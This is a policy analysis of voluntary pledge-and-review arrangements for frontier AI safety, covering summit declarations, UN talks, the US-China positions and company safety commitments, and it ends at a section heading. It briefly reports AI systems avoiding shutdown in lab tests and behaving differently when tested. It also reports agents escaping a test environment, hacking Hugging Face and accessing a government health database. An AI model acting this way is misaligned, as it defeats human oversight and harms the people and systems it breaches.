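# Voluntary national commitments and public review as a route to broad participation in frontier AI safety

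## What pledge and review means, and what it would have to achieve for frontier AI

Pledge and review is an international arrangement in which each country chooses its own commitments, reports on them publicly and is reviewed by other countries, with no penalties for falling short. The best-known example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Since 2023, governments have also made voluntary promises about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and some researchers want to organise those promises in the same way. Such an arrangement would probably be easy to join. It is much less clear whether the few countries that build the strongest AI systems would join, and whether they would then do anything they would not have done anyway.

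### Frontier AI and the risks that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers have to define which models count, and most have used a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set it at 10<sup>26</sup>. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals whose lowest thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, a ten-thousandfold difference. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a US executive order of June 2026 instead set up a classified process for designating "covered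 frontier models". Two governments could therefore both promise to test frontier models and have different models in mind.

The case for international action is that a model trained in one country can cause harm in others. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists that the General Assembly established in 2025, surveys these harms. One is misuse. A capable model may let a novice carry out a cyberattack or work with dangerous biology, though the panel says the extent of the biological risk remains uncertain. Another is loss of control. Developers lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Accidents can also spread because much of the world uses the same software. An AI model recently found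 a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program used worldwide to process video. An AI agent (a system that acts on a computer with little supervision) that damaged such a component would cause trouble far from its home country.

### The pledge, the report, the review and the next pledge

The process begins with a national commitment, a measure or target that a government sets for itself and announces to others. In the climate version, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, a country may pledge goals, actions or policies, and other countries review them. For AI, a government might pledge that from 2028 a state institute will test every frontier model built on its territory before release.

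Each year that government would publish a report giving the number of models released, the number tested, how long the institute had to test each one, and the action it took on bad results. Reviewers from other governments, or experts those governments appoint, would compare the report with the pledge and question the officials responsible. After a few years the government would make a new pledge. Advocates of the method hope it would go further than the first, because the first round would have shown what is feasible and other countries would have raised their own pledges in the meantime.

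Under pledge and review, the review has to give governments a reason to keep their pledges, as penalties do elsewhere. In *Paris*, an early assessment of the climate agreement, Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) argued that pledge and review works only with transparency, because only then does a government put its reputation at stake. Without transparency, they expected governments to renege unobserved and issue misleading statements about doing so.

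Transparency is hard to get in AI. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations panel, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Some models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A government's annual report on its frontier AI could therefore consist largely of what companies had told it, and a foreign reviewer would be even further removed from the original data.

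### How it differs from binding targets and from penalties

Climate policy used to rely on negotiated targets and timetables. Governments bargained over one another's emission cuts, measured from 1990 levels, and wrote them into the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States refused to ratify it. Canada ratified it, fell far short of its target and withdrew. Keohane and Oppenheimer attribute part of the failure to the fact that diplomats set the targets in international negotiations, with little input from domestic politics. A government that writes its own pledge can fit it to what its legislature and industries will accept. The drawback, on their account, is that obligations are vague and governments have a great deal of discretion.

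A target can be legally binding even if a country faces little penalty for missing it, as Canada's exit shows. By contrast, if a member of the World Trade Organization breaks its rules, other members can penalize it by withdrawing trade benefits. Keohane and Oppenheimer think this works because the benefits are specific and because exporters in the injured country will support retaliation.

The strongest AI powers probably would not accept such penalties, and probably no one could impose them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the compute used for training. Finke concludes that, unless the signatories had some technical means of halting each other's AI development, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Pledge and review relies on the same motive. A treaty would still settle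 who must do what, which voluntary pledges leave open, but between great powers the two approaches may differ less in practice than in law.

### Participation and coverage

Participation is the number of countries that join an arrangement. Coverage is the share of the regulated activity, here frontier AI development, that takes place in those countries. In climate policy, high participation came with high coverage, as the 187 countries that submitted plans for Paris produced 95% of the world's emissions.

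An AI agreement could include most of the UN's 193 member states and still cover only a small share of AI development. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. Notable AI models are similarly concentrated, with 59 from institutions in the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. The table applies the panel's figures to four hypothetical memberships.

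| Members | Share of UN members | Share of computing power | Share of notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 countries, without the United States and China | 98% | at most 10% | at most 12% |
| The United States and China alone | 1% | 90% | 88% |
| Every country except China | 99% | 85% | 67% |
| Every country except the United States | 99% | 25% | 45% |

An arrangement of 190 countries could call itself nearly universal and leave about nine-tenths of the activity outside.

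These percentages are rough. The research group Epoch AI found the same 75% and 15% in its own dataset, which held an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. It also cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since companies rent computing power across borders. Coverage would therefore depend on whether a government's pledge applied to the data centres in its territory or to the companies based there. Not every large cluster trains frontier models, either. These caveats are unlikely to overturn a gap of nine to one.

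The other 190 countries still matter, partly because some of them host companies that dominate a step in the chip supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and each has at least 80% of its market. A country with no frontier developers today could also host one fairly soon, since Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. And many of the people exposed to harm from frontier AI live in countries that have had little say in how it is governed. The panel cites a count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, although all 193 UN members had a seat at the Geneva dialogue where the panel presented its findings.

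### Ambition and compliance

Ambition is how far a commitment goes beyond what the country would have done anyway. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same country without its pledge, but existing policy sometimes gives a fair idea of what the country would have done. Under the American executive order of June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues describe it, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. If the United States pledged the same thing internationally, the pledge would have no ambition, however useful the access might be. A pledge to have independent testers use that access and publish their findings would go further, because the order does not mention testing.

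Compliance is whether a country or company does what it pledged. A high compliance rate can mislead. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states often comply with treaties because the treaties they wrote require little of them. This risk is greater when each state writes its own pledge and nobody else has to agree to the wording.

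The Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015) says that an international regime's effectiveness depends on ambition, participation and compliance. Climate law scholar Daniel Bodansky, quoted by the ASU College of Law that year, referred more precisely to "how many and which countries participate", which includes coverage as well as the number of countries. He also warned that better compliance may gain nothing if it reduces participation or ambition. *Participation, ambition and compliance* (Tørstad 2020) calls this problem the "effectiveness trilemma".

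The effect on safety can be thought of as the product of these factors. Suppose the United States and China, which together have 90% of the computing power, both joined and kept every promise. If the promises only restated current policy, they would have no effect on safety. Demanding promises from 190 other countries would have almost no effect if they covered models that none of those countries builds.

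### Why AI safety is only partly like clean air

Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. Keohane and Oppenheimer liken the climate problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but cannot stop countries that cut nothing from sharing the benefit.

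Some AI safety measures protect people outside the country that takes them. If an American company holds back a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, people in Kenya and Brazil are safer too, without contributing anything themselves.

But the company may also have let its rivals get ahead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers stopped for three months of testing while Chinese developers carried on, they would lose more than two-fifths of that lead; if both stopped, the gap would stay the same. Cutting emissions also makes a country less competitive, by raising energy prices, so the difference is one of degree. But governments fear that a few months in AI could give a country a lasting strategic advantage, which a few extra months of burning coal does not. Because of the same fear, Finke's proposed treaty would let a member leave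 on four months' notice so that it could stay ahead of an outsider that had begun to build.

AI safety also differs from clean air in ways that favour cooperation. Developers do some safety work for their own sake, because a bank will not buy an AI agent that leaks its customers' data. Governments can share methods for testing models without slowing their own companies much. Pledges to take such measures should attract many countries with little worry about free riders. Pledges to delay or withhold a model are harder to secure, because a government will want to know that its rivals are doing the same. They may also achieve less if even one capable developer stays out. Unlike emissions, which add up gradually, a single reckless project could cause a disaster despite everyone else's caution.

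### Sanctions and market-access incentives

If concern for reputation is too weak to bring countries in, governments can attach material consequences to joining. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a commitment or refusing to make one. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* distinguishes these uses as the enforcement of compliance and the enforcement of participation. A market-access incentive is a trade, investment or technology benefit that depends on joining an arrangement or meeting its standard. For example, governments could give quicker approval to exports of advanced chips to countries that have published a pledge and accepted a review.

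Whether a measure is an incentive or a punishment depends on what a country had beforehand. Keohane and Oppenheimer mention that a state may lose landing rights if it fails to follow aviation safety rules. For a country with no flights to its neighbour, an offer of landing rights in return for meeting the rules is an incentive, and declining it leaves the country where it was. Suppose the country accepts, and over the next ten years its airline buys aircraft for the route and hires crews. If the neighbour then withdraws the rights, the airline grounds the planes and dismisses people, and the government will see this as a punishment, even though the neighbour has only stopped granting a favour.

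Access to computing power could also become a means of coercion. The United Nations panel refers to the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" from countries that depend on foreign suppliers. A government that foresees this dependence may hesitate to accept the access. Once members' hospitals, banks and ministries depend on imported AI, the threat of losing it could act as a penalty, even if the arrangement's text still contains none.

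Whether pledge and review could work for frontier AI depends on who joins, and above all on whether the United States and China do. It also depends on what members promise beyond their existing plans, and whether they and their companies then do it in a way that outsiders can check. It is also unclear whether market access would draw in the countries that build frontier AI, or only the ones that buy it from them.

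## AI summit declarations and UN talks, 2023 to 2026

Governments have not yet set up pledge and review for frontier AI. The closest they have come is a series of summits at which the host offered every delegation the same declaration to sign and, since July 2026, a round of talks at the United Nations. Countries wrote no individual pledges at these meetings, which therefore provide little evidence of how ambitious such pledges would be, but do show which countries will sign a common text on AI and what kind of text leads some to refuse.

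### The four summits

The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea held the next in May 2024, with the United Kingdom as co-chair. France followed in February 2025 and India in February 2026. The table draws on official copies of the declarations: *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) from the British government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from the Australian Department of Industry, the Paris text and list (2025) from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) from the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

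| Declaration | Signatories | US | China | UK | What governments promised | Reporting or review of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | To study frontier risks together, develop policies at home and meet again in 2024 | None |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | To support AI safety institutes and link them in a network | An intention to "report progress", with no date or reviewer |
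| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | To identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit | None |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | To widen access to AI, study its effects on jobs and energy, and start UN talks | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | To "take note" of voluntary schemes on access, skills, science and security | None |

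Published totals differ, partly because countries kept joining. New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration in October 2024. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 signatories for Paris, one more than the Canadian list. Eighty-six countries and two organisations had signed the New Delhi declaration by 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

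At Bletchley, governments including the United States and China agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They made modest commitments to build a shared body of evidence and to develop their own policies, which could differ "based on national circumstances". They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but no government agreed to report its own actions to the others.

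Seoul produced two declarations. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the first and said they wanted to connect their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test models. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the second a day later, and it is the most specific text on frontier safety from any of the four summits. The ministers named two capabilities that could make a model a severe danger. One was giving meaningful help to groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other was evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds, meaning the levels at which a risk would be severe unless somebody took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. That gave outsiders a date on which to ask for them. (AI companies announced safety commitments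 of their own at the same summit.)

The date passed, and the Paris declaration contains no thresholds. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but the word "frontier" does not appear in the declaration. Most of the text concerns access to AI, open models, jobs and energy. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading material. Practical results included a platform to support public-interest AI projects and a plan for a network of observatories on AI and work.

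The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "frontier", "safety" or "risk". Under most of its seven themes, the signatories took note of a scheme, such as a charter on access to AI resources or a set of principles for retraining workers. On security, they said that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the value of voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks, along with a voluntary platform for sharing tools and benchmarks. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel. India delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained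 that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security with great urgency in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

### Wider signature and weaker texts

Larger groups of countries generally signed weaker texts. The 27 ministers at Seoul and the 28 countries at Bletchley wrote about catastrophic harm and severe risk. The 58 countries in Paris mentioned safety only in passing, and the 89 at New Delhi did not use the word "safety" at all.

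Four summits are too few to show that the size of the group made the later declarations thin, and a small summit in 2026 might have produced a thin one too. The later summits also had different hosts and took place in a different political climate. The United States changed presidents between the Seoul and Paris summits, and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience he was not there "to talk about AI safety". Some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi summit had continued a shift from governance to commerce that began in Paris.

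In Seoul, the 27 ministers agreed to more than the ten leaders had the day before, so adding countries does not automatically dilute a text. China was absent from both lists, and which countries are involved may matter more than how many.

The American shift is more informative, because the same administration refused to sign the Paris declaration and then signed the New Delhi one a year later. The Paris signatories made international governance of AI one of their six priorities, reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on it, and mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. The New Delhi signatories did not use the word "governance" and wrote instead of "respecting national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures".

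The day before India released that text, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States signed the global declaration without contradicting this position, since the text contained nothing that Kratsios had rejected. Diplomacy probably helped as well, because the United States and India had signed a bilateral statement in favour of a business-friendly approach that same Friday, and refusing to sign the host's declaration a day later would have been awkward.

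Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration is harder to explain. The government said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says he finds it difficult to see what exactly the government disagreed with. Britain later signed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on both subjects. It made the same choice as the United States both times, which may explain its decisions better than the wording of the texts does.

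These choices greatly affected coverage. More than twice as many countries signed in Paris as at the Seoul ministerial meeting. But by the UN panel's computing figures, the signatories' share of the world's largest AI supercomputers fell from at least three-quarters to at most a quarter, because the United States did not sign. In New Delhi, the share rose back above nine-tenths. New Delhi had the highest participation of the four summits and, along with Bletchley, the best coverage, but its commitments were the least demanding.

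### The UN Global Dialogue

The summits are by invitation, and the host sets the agenda, while the UN General Assembly created a forum for all its members, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. According to Tanner and colleagues, all 193 member states sat alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups for sessions on the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries with and without AI, safety, and human rights and oversight.

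Six months of consultations before the meeting had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and the ability to govern AI, among other things. Most other groups put safety first. This matters for any arrangement meant to attract most of the world's countries. A government with no frontier developer in its country has little to regulate, and a promise to test frontier models would require nothing of it and bring it little benefit. Training, computing power or access to expertise would give it a reason to take part. It is also likely to judge the arrangement by whether that help arrives, which depends on the richer members and is not directly connected to how carefully anyone builds models.

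Tanner and colleagues summarise a later forum where participants were divided about the Geneva meeting. Several thought it had given governments in the global South their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

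The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the scientific panel that informs it has a three-year term. A pledge-and-review process needs a body that lasts long enough to compare the pledges with the results, so the General Assembly would have to extend the mandate before the dialogue could host such a process.

### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

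A smaller group of governments asked for much more in September 2026. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, who had signed the call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

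The first version had 22 signatories. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they were the leaders of 21 countries and the president of the European Commission. Among them were Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) gives the wording of their requests, which they addressed to three audiences:

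- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
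- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The signatories did not say what the thresholds would be. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the Call is not binding and sets up neither an agency nor a testing regime. The signatories also did not propose slowing AI down, although the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slowdown earlier that month. Still, two of the requests would supply information that pledge and review needs. Shared incident reports would give reviewers some evidence, and trusted evaluators could produce information that did not come from the companies.

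The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the Call. Most notable AI models come from the first two, so the governments asking for mandatory tests had jurisdiction over few of the relevant developers. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, seems to have had this in mind when he said, in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, that the risks cross borders and that countries must keep looking for practical ways to bring in others. The Call stayed open to further endorsements, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it.

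Not every absent country was opposed. France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI two days after the launch, the Council's first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit models themselves, but also that France intended to compete in building them. In November he presented a separate Paris Call for AI Safety. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the call and promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked effective means of enforcement.

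### The American and Chinese positions

The American government repeated its objection to global governance twice in the week of the Call. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council the next day, Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the American and Chinese positions at that meeting as opposite.

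China favours international institutions and would like to host one. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation, which suggests checking on developers is not its main purpose. China did not sign the Call, but it does not seem to disagree with the Call's central principle. The signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and President Xi Jinping said something very similar in Washington three days later.

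The American position rules out the kind of UN institution that the Call's signatories wanted to explore. It might allow pledge and review, since each government would write its own pledge and keep its own laws. The public review would be harder for the United States to accept. If foreign experts questioned American officials about American companies every year, Kratsios might well see that as the drift he had warned against.

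At their Washington summit that same week, Trump and Xi reached a narrower agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and discussing the technology's risks and benefits. The two governments scheduled a first dialogue for November. The leaders planned to meet again that month at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and later at the G20 in Florida. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* notes that the Chinese statement was one page long and had few details.

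Unlike the Call, the channel has only two members, but they have about nine-tenths of the computing power. A working channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from one country damaged a hospital network in the other and officials needed to establish quickly that it was not an attack. But neither government announced any change in how its companies build or test models, and neither promised to publish what passes through the channel.

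It also depends on a willingness to tell a rival about one's own failures. After the summit, Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead, that he was "not looking to open it up", and that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Finke estimates the lead at about seven months. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but will find it very difficult to act together because they see AI as a means of competition.

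### Two explanations for the long list of signatures

In New Delhi, two people gave AFP opposing views of the declaration. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, said the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all". He wanted countries to build on the voluntary agreements until they had binding ones. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, called the text "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the United States' decision to sign, after it had refused to do so in Paris, as a sign that the AI industry approved of the text.

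If Russell is right, governments that keep meeting should gradually get used to cooperating and become willing to promise more. They have kept meeting, and 26 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley also signed at New Delhi, despite the quarrel in Paris. At least nine of the countries whose ministers discussed thresholds at Seoul later signed the Call, which revived the idea of thresholds. But the summit declarations became less specific over the same period. The governments behind the Call also had a more immediate reason to act, since AI agents had just broken into real systems. They might have signed it even without the Bletchley summit.

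Kak's explanation fits the American record better. The United States refused a text that endorsed international governance, signed one that left it out, and rejected the idea in three speeches in 2026. The explanation is less convincing for countries such as Canada, Germany and Singapore, which signed the New Delhi declaration and seven months later asked for mandatory testing and an institution that could verify it. Those countries apparently wanted more than the summit had offered, but they do not build most of the models.

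The next AI summit is due in Geneva in 2027. The host could easily test the two explanations by adding a sentence to the declaration that commits every signatory to publish, within a year, what it has done about frontier safety. If the number of signatories then fell from the 89 at New Delhi to about the 21 behind the Call, many countries probably signed at New Delhi because the declaration required nothing of them.

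## Company pledges and public reports: Seoul, Hiroshima and the White House

Governments at the AI summits never agreed to report regularly on their own conduct, so the evidence about public reporting on AI safety comes from companies. Since 2023, governments have repeatedly convened AI developers and asked them for public promises, and some developers have published accounts of what they did. This is the closest AI has come to pledge and review. Researchers have compared some of the promises with the public record, which gives early evidence of how companies behave when nobody can punish them for falling short.

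The table compares the five main schemes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs the Hiroshima scheme.

| Scheme | Companies | What they promised to publish | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 | Reports on what new models can and cannot do | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | A safety framework with risk thresholds | Nobody |
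| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | About 20 organisations in the first round | Answers to a common questionnaire | Nobody |
| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 | Nothing | An auditor that each company hires |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No list of signatories | Nothing | Nobody |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made the first promises to the Biden White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight commitments. They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward outsiders who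 reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any that companies had released by then, so a company some way behind the frontier could have signed it without having to do anything. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

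Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal model weights. A company got a point for a question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

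The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between topics.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
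| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures only because the paper gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, zero in the text and full marks in the detailed scores. The 92% at the top is a little inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

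Companies did well on some promises that suited their business. All sixteen described their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two to show that their testing covered every kind of risk on the White House's list.

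The overall average makes the record on frontier safety look worse than it was. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, were the six highest scorers and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Some of those ten do little model development, yet they had made the same promise as OpenAI to guard model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend writing different commitments for companies that do different work. Countries differ even more than companies in the work they do, which is a point in favour of letting each country write its own commitments.

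The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the two-month head start probably explains little of the difference. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. If so, much of the gap reflects which companies signed early, and signing itself may have changed little.

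A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company has good reason not to explain exactly how it protects its weights. A high score can also mislead, because a company can earn points by publishing a document. OpenAI got full marks for testing its models, but its agents hacked Hugging Face eighteen months after the period the study covers. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack.

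At least eight companies published some account of how they had kept their promises, but the researchers disagreed with parts of these accounts. Meta counted its public documents about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for finding security flaws but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. A reviewer under pledge and review would raise similar questions, but here the companies did not have to answer them.

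The study could not establish how ambitious the pledges were. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories should publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did. Anthropic already keeps a web page listing its commitments and the actions it has taken on each, although the White House had not asked for anything similar.

### The Seoul commitments

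At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, the French company Mistral, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and three Chinese developers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). China signed neither of the governments' declarations in Seoul, so the company commitments had a wider reach than the declarations.

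*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main promises. Companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain in advance what they would do if a model reached one. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold. No government promised anything as demanding at any of the four summits.

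By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) had published a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories had, so the rate outside China was 71%. Anyone could check online whether a company had kept this promise. The companies did fairly well compared with the ministers at Seoul, whose hoped-for thresholds never appeared in the Paris declaration.

A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, the company's tests for them and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic's thresholds cover AI that can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that can do AI research on its own. OpenAI's cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. The safeguards range from filtering user requests, for moderate risks, to withholding a model that is too dangerous to release. Some companies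 also promise to inform a government. Google DeepMind, for example, has said it will share information with the authorities when a model reaches one of its critical levels.

These thresholds have affected at least one release. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold, so it tightened the security around the model's weights and made it harder for users to get past its safeguards. But a comparison from Oxford, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that frameworks differ in their terms and in how specific they are. Two companies could get the same result on the same test and act differently, yet both keep their promises.

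It is uncertain how much of this is due to the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit, so it had already done what it pledged to do. Some of the other eleven might have followed its example without a summit, although the deadline gave them a reason not to delay.

In February 2026 Anthropic also withdrew a major promise, revising its policy to drop the commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems: a company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. The policy director of METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had helped develop the original policy, worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which companies accept a little more risk each time without ever crossing a clear line. The free-rider problem had been a theoretical objection to voluntary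 pledges until Anthropic, which had taken its pledge seriously enough to write the first policy, gave it as the reason for abandoning the most demanding part. Outsiders at least noticed the change, because the policy was public.

The Chinese record is thinner, but Chinese companies have made other pledges. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the findings. A foreign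 government would learn little from these pledges about whether Chinese developers are careful, even if the developers are keeping them.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

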